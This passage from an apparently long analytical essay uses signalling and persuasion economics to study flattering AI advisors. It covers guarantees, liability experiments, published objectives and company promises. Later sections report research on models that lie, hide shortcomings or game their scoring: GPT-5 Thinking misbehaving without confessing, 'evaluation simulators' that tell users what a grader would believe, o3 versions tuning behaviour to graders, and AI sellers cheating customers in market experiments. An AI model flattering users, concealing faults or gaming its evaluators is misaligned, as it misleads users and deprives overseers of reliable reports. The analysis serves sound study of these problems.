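With *k* equal to 1, the advisor claims 0.62 for a plan of quality 0.50, and the user subtracts 0.12. Under cheap talk, the advisor would have responded by claiming 0.74, but now the penalty for the larger lie would exceed the gain. Claiming only 0.50 would also leave the advisor worse off, because a user who expected exaggeration would take that to mean 0.38. The user therefore learns the exact quality, even though the advisor exaggerates and incurs a penalty for it.

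This breaks down for the best plans, because no claim can be higher than 1. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which every plan above about 0.83 gets the maximum claim, so the user cannot tell those plans apart. If lying costs a quarter as much, the cutoff falls to about 0.56. Kartik proves that, however costly lying is, the best plans share a claim in any equilibrium where better plans never get lower claims. The claims are still far more informative than cheap talk, which at the same bias could convey only "weak" or "promising".

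Credulous users can have a similar effect, because an advisor that exaggerated too much would push them beyond the action it wanted them to take. Otherwise, lying has to have consequences for an AI advisor, which usually requires someone who sometimes finds out the truth and can penalise the model in training or the company in court.

### Whether criticism proves honesty

An advisor trained for approval loses approval when it gives unwelcome advice. In the running example, criticism proves honesty only until pleasers value a reputation for honesty more than the approval they would lose by criticising.

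Suppose a pleaser loses 1 unit of approval when it criticises a plan, and the user's complete trust, compared with none, is worth *V* units to it in later business. Criticism raises the user's belief that the advisor is honest to 100%, while praise lowers it to 43%. The difference is worth 0.57*V*, so pleasers start to criticise when *V* exceeds about 1.75. As they criticise more often, criticism becomes weaker evidence of honesty. The outcome is stable when the gap between the two beliefs has shrunk to 1/*V*.

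| Value of full trust, *V* | Plans that pleasers criticise | Chance of honesty after criticism | Chance of honesty after praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 or less | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| 2 | 5% | 94% | 44% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 55% |

As a reputation for honesty becomes more valuable, criticism does less to earn one and tells the client less about the plan. If *V* is 4 and pleasers choose at random which plans to criticise, a criticised plan is 80% likely to be bad, down from 90%.

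Pleasers can also look for criticism that carries a penalty of less than 1. For example, they can object to the title of a business plan and praise the rest. A user who asks for brutal feedback may enjoy it, and a pleaser will give it for the same reason it praises others. Criticism is evidence of honesty only to the extent that the user didn't want it and the advisor had reason to know that.

An advisor that shares the user's goals can be tempted to criticise too much. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. If the analyst recommended better relations, officials might suspect a bias and discount the analyst's later advice. An analyst who cared only about good policy might therefore give bad advice now to have influence later.

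In Morris's model, an advisor gives advice on two decisions, and the decision maker learns the facts after the first. The advisor is either well-meaning or biased in a known direction. In the second round, advisors have no reputation left to protect, so well-meaning ones tell the truth and biased ones always recommend the option they favour. This second round is the same as the running example, and Morris's formula gives the same 67% chance that a praised plan is good.

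If advisors behave in the same way in the first round, the user's belief that the advisor is honest changes as follows:

| Verdict and outcome | Chance that the advisor is honest |
|---|---|
| Before any advice | 60% |
| Praise, and the plan proves good | 57% |
| Praise, and the plan proves bad | 13% |
| Criticism, whatever the outcome | 100% |

Praise damages the advisor's reputation even when it turns out to be right, because pleasers praise every good plan and honest advisors praise only nine in ten. An honest advisor that thinks a plan is good would be trusted more if it called the plan bad. The lie would make today's decision worse and later decisions better informed. Suppose the user invests in proportion to the chance that the plan is good, and loses the square of any error, as in Morris's model. With the numbers above, the lie does more good than harm if the later decision matters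 more than about 18 times as much as the present one.

Once well-meaning advisors criticise good plans, users take criticism less seriously. A false criticism then does less damage, so advisors are more tempted to make one. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the first round of advice conveys nothing, because well-meaning advisors try so hard to distinguish themselves from biased ones that users can't tell them apart. This happens only when the present decision is comparatively minor, so the advice is lost where it matters least. An AI advisor that answers many small questions for the same user may be in this position.

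Concern for reputation also has benefits, since it can make biased advisors more truthful and lets the decision maker learn who is biased. In one of Morris's examples, where advisors are right 75% of the time, biased ones always lie if the two decisions matter equally to them. If they care ten times as much about the second, they sometimes tell the truth in the first round, mainly when their reputation is neither very good nor very bad. Overall, the decision maker can end up better or worse off than if reputations did not exist.

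The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased advisor leans. If some advisors flattered every plan and equally many condemned every plan, an honest advisor choosing between praise and criticism would have no reason to lie. An advisor that valued telling the truth for its own sake would also be less tempted to lie. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, show that the distortion can reverse, with unbiased experts protecting their reputations by deliberately taking the stance that looks biased. A developer that rewarded its model for seeming independent could therefore get one that finds fault with good plans, and users could not tell this from honesty either.

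### Whether withholding a model is a signal

A company can also bear a cost in public, for example when its own tests show that a finished model deceives users and acts without permission, and the company announces that it will not release the model.

The company gives up revenue by doing this. Under Spence's condition, the sacrifice signals good character only if it would cost a less scrupulous company more. It is hard to see why a single decision would, since either company would lose the same sales. A company that cared only about profit might also withhold such a model, because businesses are unlikely to want software that exceeds its authority, and withdrawing a model after launch could cost more than never releasing it.

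The decision would still be some evidence about the company. If scrupulous companies always withheld such a model and unscrupulous ones did so half the time, a user's confidence that the company is scrupulous would rise from 60% to 75%, the same increase as from any sign of honesty that half of pleasers copy. But this is evidence about the company's standards for release, and the user would learn little about whether the models it does sell flatter people.

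A standing rule to withhold any model that fails a certain test would come closer to meeting Spence's condition, because a company whose models usually pass would lose much less by following it than one whose models usually fail. For the rule to work as a signal, outsiders would have to know the test and see the results.

### How large a guarantee has to be

Guarantees have the same property, since they cost a company most when its advice is bad. Suppose a pleaser, or the company behind it, gains 1 by praising a bad plan. The company promises to pay *L* if a plan it praised turns out to have been bad, but users can prove this only a quarter of the time. Praising a plan that is certainly bad then costs *L*/4 on average, so *L* must be at least 4 to cancel the gain.

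If the payment is 4, an honest advisor loses an average of 0.1 each time it praises a plan, because one in ten of the plans it praises is bad and a quarter of those lead to a payment. A pleaser that praises every plan loses an average of 0.5 each time, because half of the plans it praises are bad.

The pleaser pays five times as much, but if it gains 1 from every act of praise, it still comes out ahead. A payment of 4 deters only a pleaser that is certain the plan is bad. If the pleaser thinks the plan is bad with probability *p*, praise stops being profitable when

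*L* ≥ 1 / (0.25*p*) = 4 / *p*.

| What the pleaser knows about a bad plan | *p* | Smallest payment that deters it | Average cost to an honest advisor of each act of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certain that the plan is bad | 1 | 4 | 0.10 |
| It judges plans as well as an honest advisor does | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| It does not judge plans at all | 0.5 | 8 | 0.20 |

If an honest advisor also gains 1 from praise, it still benefits from guaranteeing its praise as long as the payment is below 40. Payments between 8 and 40 therefore separate honest advisors from pleasers that praise blindly, just as education levels between 1 and 2 separate the workers in Spence's example.

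A pleaser that can judge plans can instead guarantee only the ones it thinks are good. Once the payment exceeds 4.4, its guaranteed praise is as accurate as an honest advisor's, and a plan that receives it is 90% likely to be good. The chance that the advisor is honest is still only 60%, but the user doesn't need to know which type it is to rely on its guaranteed praise.

The size of the payment, *L*, also determines how cautious the advisor is. An advisor that gains 1 from praise will withhold it from any plan whose chance of being bad exceeds 4/*L*. A user who would go ahead only if at least 75% confident that a plan is good wants praise withheld when the chance of a bad plan exceeds 25%, which requires a payment of 16. A much larger payment would stop the advisor from praising plans that the user would have been right to pursue.

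Grossman (1981) is a classic source for the idea that a warranty can signal quality. A full warranty costs less for a seller of reliable goods, who expects fewer claims than a seller of unreliable ones. Bauer notes that full cover is the natural benchmark when the buyer cannot affect whether the product fails. If the buyer can affect this, economic models usually predict partial cover.

With a business plan, the buyer clearly affects the result. An owner with full cover has less reason to work hard, and one whose business is struggling might prefer to close it and claim the payout. Partial cover reduces this temptation, but it also reduces what a pleaser stands to lose. The company could instead promise to pay a charity. The user would then gain nothing by failing, but would also have little reason to prove that the advice was bad.

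### Why it matters who promises first

Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studied games in which both sides can make binding promises before anyone knows the facts. The advisor can offer a guarantee, the user can offer a tip for good results, and either can promise to destroy money if a certain outcome occurs. The facts always become known after the user has acted.

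One of Geffner's examples fits a user whose plan has an even chance of being good. The advisor gets 4 whenever the user goes ahead. The user gets 4 by going ahead with a good plan, 2 by dropping a bad one, and nothing otherwise. Without promises, the advisor's recommendation gives the user no information, and the user always goes ahead. The user then gets 2 on average and the advisor gets 4.

Suppose both sides now make their promises at the same time. The advisor promises to destroy 5 if the user goes ahead with a bad plan, and the user promises to destroy 12 in that case. If that happened, the advisor would lose 1 overall, so it has a reason to give honest advice. The user's promise stops the advisor from withdrawing its own, because a user who could lose 12 won't go ahead on advice they don't trust, and an advisor without a guarantee would make no sale. The user follows the honest advice,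 and nobody has to destroy anything.

Geffner treats this outcome as a welfare loss because the total for both sides falls from 6 to 5. But the 6 includes what the advisor gains when the user goes ahead with a bad plan. The user's own average rises from 2 to 3 while the advisor's falls from 4 to 2, so the outcome is better for someone who wants advice they can trust.

The order of the promises affects which outcomes are possible:

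| Who promises first | Lowest total for both sides | Is the highest total always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Can be lower than without promises | No |
| The advisor | Equal to the best total from always taking the same action | No |
| The user | Can be lower than without promises | Yes |

When both sides promise at once, each has to take the other's promise as fixed, which can keep them in a poor outcome. An advisor that goes first can protect their total payoff by designing a guarantee that works whatever the user offers in response. But that guarantee makes the user take the same action whatever the facts are, so the advisor's knowledge isn't used. A user who goes first can set penalties that make it unprofitable for the advisor to fall back on advice that ignores the facts. The advisor then chooses its own promise with those penalties in place.

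AI companies usually write the terms of service and users accept them, which resembles the case where the advisor goes first. A large buyer, such as a hospital, could instead go first by announcing how much it will pay for which results. Geffner's results assume that promises are binding, that nobody runs out of money and that the facts can always be established. The last two assumptions are especially doubtful for AI advice.

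### An experiment on liability

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared liability with other remedies in a laboratory market. Credence goods are services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after paying for them, such as car repairs, medical treatment and much AI advice.

In the experiment, 936 students traded in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. Each customer had either a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. The seller knew and could provide a basic treatment at a cost of 2 or a thorough one at a cost of 6. The thorough treatment solved either problem, while the basic one solved only the minor problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6. Customers saw the seller's prices before deciding whether to trade.

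Dulleck and colleagues varied four conditions, in all 16 combinations:

- liability, under which sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem
- verifiability, under which customers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers could not charge for the other one
- reputation, which let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- competition, which let customers choose among the four sellers.

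| Condition | Customers who traded | Serious problems treated inadequately | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability | 82% | ruled out | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | ruled out | 92% |

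Standard theory predicted that liability or verifiability would each be enough for an efficient market, but only liability was. Customers earned an average of 1.00 without liability, less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out of the market, and 2.12 with it. Sellers still overcharged under liability, billing for the thorough treatment in 75% of the cases where the customer needed and received only the basic one. Customers also paid more on average with liability, 7.77 compared with 7.08 without it.

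Verifiability failed largely because sellers set prices that made the basic treatment more profitable, then gave it to people who needed the thorough one. A chatbot that shows every step it took is similarly transparent. The user can see what it did but may be unable to tell whether it was what they needed.

Reputation persuaded more customers to trade without making sellers treat them better. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may have made customers too trusting, though customers knew only their own history with each seller. A theoretical study, *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025), similarly shows that customers can become worse off as the share of honest experts rises, because they accept recommendations more readily and so give dishonest experts more to gain by cheating.

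The liability results are an upper limit on what a guarantee could achieve. Sellers in the experiment could not provide an inadequate treatment, so no customer had to prove a failure or collect a payment. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose outside the laboratory. A patient may be unable to prove to a court that they are still in pain, and a treatment's result often depends partly on what the patient does.

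### Obstacles to guaranteeing AI advice

Bauer analyses the guarantees that professional firms could offer on work they do with generative AI. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and is preparing a book on the subject for practitioners, and so has a commercial interest in it. The calculations rest on assumed values, which the paper lists, but the basic argument is simple enough to check by hand.

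The first difficulty is that users can't always prove that advice failed. A user who loses *v* when advice fails, and can prove the failure with probability *θ*, must be promised *v*/*θ* to be fully compensated on average. If a user loses $10,000 and can prove the failure a quarter of the time, the guarantee has to pay $40,000. The minimum of 4 in the running example was based on the pleaser's gain, not the user's loss, so a guarantee large enough to deter a pleaser may still not fully compensate the user. Proof can be even harder if the user asks another AI system to look for the mistake, because different systems often make the same errors.

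A court may refuse to enforce a promise to pay $40,000 for a $10,000 loss, because many legal systems restrict agreed damages that far exceed the harm. Bauer roughly estimates that courts will enforce up to about 1 times the loss in the United States, 1.5 times in Austria, and between 1.2 and 4 times in England. If the limit is 3 times the loss, full compensation is possible only when clients can prove at least a third of failures. If the limit equals the loss, they would have to prove every failure. English courts apply this restriction only to sums that fall due on a breach of contract, so careful drafting may avoid it.

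A guarantee is also worth no more than the company's ability to pay. In Bauer's model, the law is the tighter limit on small jobs, and the provider's money is on large ones. Unlike a law firm, a chatbot company may face claims from millions of users at once after a single faulty update, so even small claims could add up to more than it can pay.

Insurance would normally help with this, but insurers have begun to withdraw cover. According to Bauer, standard clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies became available in January 2026. By that spring, large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had filed to adopt them or similar wording. Insurers can still decide policy by policy whether to apply an exclusion. Some now sell specialised AI cover, but usually for no more than about $10 million to $25 million per risk.

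Bauer estimates the effect of applying the exclusions everywhere, using 24 combinations of service and country. The provider's own money is the tighter limit in 3 combinations with insurance and in 11 without it. The second figure assumes that an uninsured firm can cover 15% of what its insurer would have covered, but it stays between 10 and 18 for any share from 5% to 25%. The estimate probably overstates the immediate effect, because professional firms mostly rely on professional indemnity insurance to cover bad advice, and the standard exclusions apply to general liability policies. However, Bauer cites one insurer, W.R. Berkley, with an exclusion for professional policies.

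Some advice has no result that a company could guarantee. Nobody can tell whether a different reply to an angry relative would have gone better. Criticism of a plan is often just as hard to check, because a user who drops the plan never finds out whether it would have succeeded. A company that guaranteed its praise but not its criticism would therefore have a reason to criticise too much, like the well-meaning advisor in Morris's model.

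The company could guarantee only advice with a clear result, such as code that either passes or fails an agreed test. Failures would then be easy to prove, and the promised payments could be small. But the guarantee would give the company no financial reason to make the same model honest about a business plan or a quarrel, where users find it hardest to recognise flattery.

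## Binding commitments about how the advisor is trained and reports

A company that can't guarantee the results of its advice can still make promises about how it produces that advice. It could publish the rule its model uses to decide when to give praise, or the objective it trains the model on. Such a choice is a commitment if it is binding and made before anyone knows the facts of a particular case. Under cheap talk, the advisor sees the plan first and then picks whichever message suits it. If the user knows the rule and the advisor can't depart from it, the user can work out exactly what praise means.

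### A believable advisor can still be slanted

Bayesian persuasion is the theory of a sender who commits to a reporting rule that the receiver knows. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced it with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and decides how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full outcome.

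A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone without an investigation. Only the prosecutor benefits, even though the prosecutor never lies and the judge understands the whole arrangement.

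An AI advisor could do the same to a user who will go ahead with a plan only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. Suppose the advisor judges plans correctly 90% of the time, as in the running example, and wants users to go ahead. It can commit to praising every plan it thinks is good and 23% of those it thinks are bad. A praised plan is then 75% likely to be good. The user follows the advice but gains nothing from it on average, because at 75% the user is indifferent between going ahead and dropping the plan. If the advisor were committed to honest verdicts instead, praised plans would be 90% likely to be good. The user's gain therefore depends on which rule the company commits to.

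*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this to an AI system that reports on many yes-or-no questions at once. The user's goal is to answer as many as possible correctly, while the AI's objective is to get the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, the reporting rule that best serves the AI's objective leaves the user no better off than guessing from prior knowledge. If the facts are related, the AI's advice may help, but it can close at most half the gap between the user's prior accuracy and perfect accuracy. A user who would get 7 out of 10 answers right alone can expect to get at most 8.5 right with the advice.

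Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that commitment is a strong assumption, and describe situations where it is reasonable. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers have to register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it, and changing the design later invalidates the study. In both cases, someone other than the sender imposes the rule and can penalise a breach.

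### Why demanding users hear more of the truth

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots that offer emotional support. The chatbot detects whether a user needs support, and its objective is to keep the conversation going either way. The user wants to continue only if they think the chance that they need support is at least *x*. Without a message, they would put that chance at *p*, which is below *x*, and leave. During training, the developer chooses how often the chatbot will tell users that they are in a bad state.

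The chatbot's best rule is to say so to everyone who needs support, and to a fraction of those who don't:

false alarms = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *x*) / *x*].

If 30% of users need support, the results are as follows:

| Certainty the user requires, *x* | False alarms among users who are well | Users who keep talking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% |

The first row describes the same problem the prosecutor faces. Users who need more convincing receive fewer false alarms, because the chatbot would lose them if its warnings became less reliable.

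Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not reduce the user's payoff, which is true compared with a chatbot that conveys no information. At a threshold of 50%, the user's average payoff in the model is 0.35 with either of these chatbots, but it would be 0.50 with a truthful one.

They also argue that self-knowledge protects users. If users' own sense of how they are is right 80% of the time, the rate of false alarms in the first row falls from 43% to 11%. But this calculation assumes that the chatbot tries to convince even the users who feel well, which keeps 37.5% of users talking. The chatbot could keep slightly more by telling everyone that they are in a bad state. Its message would then carry no information, and the 38% of users who feel bad would stay because of their own feelings. Self-knowledge can therefore leave users with a chatbot that tells them nothing useful.

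In this model, scepticism protects users only because they know the rule and the developer designs it with their scepticism in mind. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called a flattering AI model "objective" gave a developer no such reason to hold back.

### Commitments that hold only some of the time

In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) studied what happens when the sender can sometimes override its own rule. In their example, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, 0 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise. The leader announces a method for producing the report, but the bank follows it only with a certain probability. Otherwise, the leader secretly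 chooses what the report concludes.

| Chance that the bank follows the method | Leader's best official report | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right three times in four | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 67% | Always right | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 67% | Conveys nothing | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm profits no more than it would without one. When the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the firm discounts good news, so the leader has to make the official report perfectly accurate to compensate, which leaves the firm better off. If the bank is even slightly less independent than that, however, no official report can make good news convincing enough for the firm to make a large investment.

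A moderately doubtful promise can thus produce more honest advice than a certain one, because the company has to promise more. The benefit disappears below some level of reliability. To find that level in the running example, suppose a company promises honest verdicts and keeps the promise in a fraction *c* of consultations, secretly praising every plan in the rest. Then

P(good | praise) = (0.5 − 0.05*c*) / (1 − 0.5*c*).

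If *c* is 60%, this gives the same 67% as before. It reaches 75% only when *c* is about 77%, so a user who requires 75% confidence should ignore praise from a company that keeps its promise less than about 77% of the time.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested these ideas in the laboratory in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022). Their 2019 working paper describes 384 New York University students who played 25 rounds in pairs. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a reporting rule, then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The message followed the announced rule with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the group.

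Senders in half the groups could send any message, while those in the other half could only state the true colour or withhold it. The researchers measured how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make, where 0 means no information and 1 means full information.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can't lie: predicted | Senders can't lie: observed |
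|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Where senders could lie, commitment made them more informative, as the theory predicts. Senders were also tempted to break the rules they announced. In the 80% group, the announced rules scored 0.43 on average, and the secret revisions scored 0.02. Receivers responded much more strongly to the announced rule when it was certain to apply than when it probably would not apply.

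When senders could not lie, commitment had the opposite effect, because it let them promise in advance to withhold good news as well as bad, so receivers could no longer infer bad news from silence. With full commitment, the theory predicts the same score whether or not senders can lie, but the observed scores were 0.34 when they could and 0.77 when they could not. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they could not commit. Preventing lies therefore helped receivers more than letting senders commit did.

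### Making the advisor's objective public

A human advisor can promise to put clients first, but can't show them a document that determines what the advisor wants. An AI developer comes closer, because it writes down the objective it rewards, trains the model on it and gives the same model to millions of users. If users could rely on the published objective, they would know something about the advisor's type before it gave any advice.

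Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, measured the value of such a disclosure. The experiments used the market from Dulleck and colleagues' study, in which customers can't tell whether they need the basic or the thorough treatment. Each market ran for only one round, so nobody could build a reputation. Erlei tested each market under three conditions: with no special rules, with verifiable treatments, and with sellers liable for solving the problem. The AI sellers and customers ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

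Efficiency here means the group's total income as a share of the highest possible total. Customers who stay out of the market still receive 1.6 each, so efficiency is about 0.27 even when no one trades.

| Sellers and customers | No special rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sellers, AI customers | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Human sellers, human customers | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
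| Selfish AI sellers, human customers | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.43 | 0.83–0.84 |

When AI systems took both roles, no customer approached a seller unless sellers were liable. The sellers charged too much, and the customers expected them to cheat. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings did cheat, and so did most sellers given no objective. In the markets without liability, the sellers chose the right treatment when Erlei told them to maximise the combined payoff of both sides. The customers could not see these instructions, and still none approached a seller.

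Human sellers were more honest than the selfish AI, though about 30% of them intended to cheat at least one customer. Without special rules, 66% of human customers approached a human seller, while 44% to 50% approached an AI seller, depending on the example data the AI had received. The AI sellers earned more than human ones and left customers worse off. In one version, the AI received 300 examples of human trading and learned to set prices that removed the incentive to cheat. Under verifiability, these prices attracted as many customers as human sellers did, but the AI still gave everyone the basic treatment.

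In the last experiment, human sellers could hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI. In some markets the AI's objective was always to maximise the seller's earnings. In others the seller could choose the objective, such as maximising the combined payoff or treating both sides equally. Customers always saw whether a seller had used the AI, but only some saw its objective. Most sellers used the AI, and more did when they could choose its objective. Sellers most often chose self-interest or the combined payoff, and about a fifth chose equality.

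The results without liability or verifiability were as follows, with earnings given per person:

| AI's objective | Efficiency | Customer's earnings | Seller's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller, disclosed | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller, hidden | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, disclosed | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish, hidden | 0.51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosure helped because customers moved to sellers with better objectives. When sellers chose the objective and customers couldn't see it, 53% of customers picked a seller with a selfish AI, attracted by its low prices. When customers could see it, only 11% did, and the share who chose an AI that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Hiding the objective removed almost the whole gain. Sellers earned most with a selfish AI whose objective was hidden, and their customers ended up with less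 than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out of the market.

These gains are probably larger than a real company could achieve by publishing its objective. Erlei guaranteed that each disclosure was true, and points out that without such a guarantee every seller would claim to care about customers. The sellers also didn't know that customers might see their choice of objective, so they had no reason to choose one to impress them. The objective was a line in the AI's instructions, which a seller could rewrite before the next customer.

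The wording of an objective matters too. Under liability, the AI that maximised the customer's and seller's combined payoff overcharged in 92% of cases, because moving money from one to the other leaves the total unchanged. A company could truthfully disclose that its model maximises "overall value" and still leave users open to exploitation.

### Who enforces a company's promises

AI companies already publish documents that resemble the disclosed objectives in Erlei's experiment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave, and by February 2025 it included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Two months later, OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o. It had not changed the rule, but its training rewarded something else. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies. Such documents let outsiders recognise a failure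 and complain about it, but the company can rewrite them and users cannot directly enforce them.

Companies have also made promises about advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers. In February, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. Users can check part of Anthropic's promise by looking for advertisements, but they can't check OpenAI's that way, because an answer that favours an advertiser's product may look just like one that recommends it on merit.

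Consumer protection law gives such statements some force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products. But a regulator would need evidence about how the company trained and ran the model, and a promise to "aim" for honest answers is hard to prove false. Neither advertising promise removes the incentive to flatter, since a company that earns its money from subscriptions also gains when users enjoy its answers.

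Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models shows how a document can look like a commitment before it binds anything. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September 2026, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore told users little about the models they were using at the time.

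Even a promise that a company has adopted may not last. Anthropic's policy on dangerous AI capabilities, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Those commitments did not concern flattery, but the case shows that a company can withdraw a promise it imposed on itself. It is most likely to do so when keeping the promise becomes burdensome, which is also when the promise matters most.

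Anthropic made the change openly, which does less damage than the secret override in Lipnowski and colleagues' model. Users who hear that a company has dropped a promise can stop relying on that promise. If the company could break it secretly, they have to discount all its advice, including the honest advice.

A company could make its promises harder to withdraw by writing them into contracts with large customers and including a notice period and a penalty for breach. Customers would still need proof that the model they are using is the one the company described. Reputation may partly replace such contracts, since *Persuasion for the long run* shows that a sender's wish to keep a good public record of accuracy can take the place of a formal commitment.

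### Rewarding honesty separately

A company can also change the reward so that the model has less to gain from flattery. But a single score for an answer mixes honesty with everything else that graders like, so an advisor that admits that its analysis is weak may lose more on helpfulness than it gains on honesty.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to separate the two by having a model write a report after its main answer (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*). In this "confession", the model lists the instructions and policies that applied to the task and states whether it followed them. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

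The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in its training, where it could invent facts, ignore instructions, scheme or exploit faults in the scoring. When the model lied or hid shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly. OpenAI reported that the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average across the tests. That is a percentage of all answers, including those with no misbehaviour, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher.

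For a user with a business plan, the equivalent would be a note under the praise saying that the model had rated the plan more highly than its own assessment justified. Such a note would be valuable because a pleaser would normally lose approval by writing it. But the method works only while the two rewards stay separate. If users gave a thumbs-down to exchanges containing confessions and the company trained on those ratings, the training would again discourage the model from confessing.

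The method also assumes that admitting a fault is the easiest way to earn the confession's reward. This is plausible for blatant misconduct, which a grader can confirm once the model points it out, but less so for flattery. A grader who can't judge the user's plan can't tell whether "I believe this plan is good" is an honest confession. And a model can confess only to faults it recognises, so one that has come to sincerely overrate its users' plans wouldn't confess to overrating them.

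### What rewarding behaviour can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues showed in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that this difficulty is general. They studied how to train an AI system to report what it believes, including about "latent" facts, which its developers can't observe. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable.

In one of their examples, a model learns from a human engineer's feedback to report whether computer code is correct. If every label the engineer gives is right, at least two strategies get a perfect score in training. The model can report whether it believes the code is correct, or it can predict what the engineer would say. The answers differ when the model later meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the flaw, while the other, which Friedl and colleagues call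 an evaluation simulator, says that the code is correct.

They prove two main results about models that perform optimally in every situation covered by the training reward:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn the pattern in them, every such model will be an evaluation simulator. Honest answers would sometimes earn less.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any method that has no preference between models that perform equally well in training.

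The first result describes an advisor whose graders reliably favour praise for certain kinds of plan. The second is more troubling for a company that wants to commit to honesty. Such a company could hire excellent graders, reward only correct verdicts, publish its method and follow it exactly, and still end up with a model that tells users what a grader would have believed. The model would be least reliable on plans with flaws that a grader would miss, where users most need an advisor more accurate than the graders.

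Friedl and colleagues' second result shows only that honest training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, not that it always fails, and they give no probability. Real training methods are also more likely to produce some models than others that score equally well, and the more likely ones might happen to be honest. The proof assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the further problem of a model whose concepts differ from theirs.

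There is some evidence that this danger arises in practice. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments with versions of o3, later versions adjusted their behaviour more to what they believed the grader wanted. The confession results are evidence against this, since the model often admitted faults in situations its training had not covered. But graders reward confessions too, so a model that has learned to confess only what a grader would catch looks the same in training as one that confesses everything it knows.

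The theorem does not rule out methods that use more than the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to give feedback on what the model believes as well as what it says. A company could commit to such a method, but users would have to trust the company's reading of the model's beliefs.

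## Track records and reputation

A user who can't inspect how a company trained its model may still be able to see how the model's past advice turned out. In the running example, the chance that the advisor is honest falls from 60% to 13% if it praises a plan that then fails, but only to 57% if the plan succeeds.

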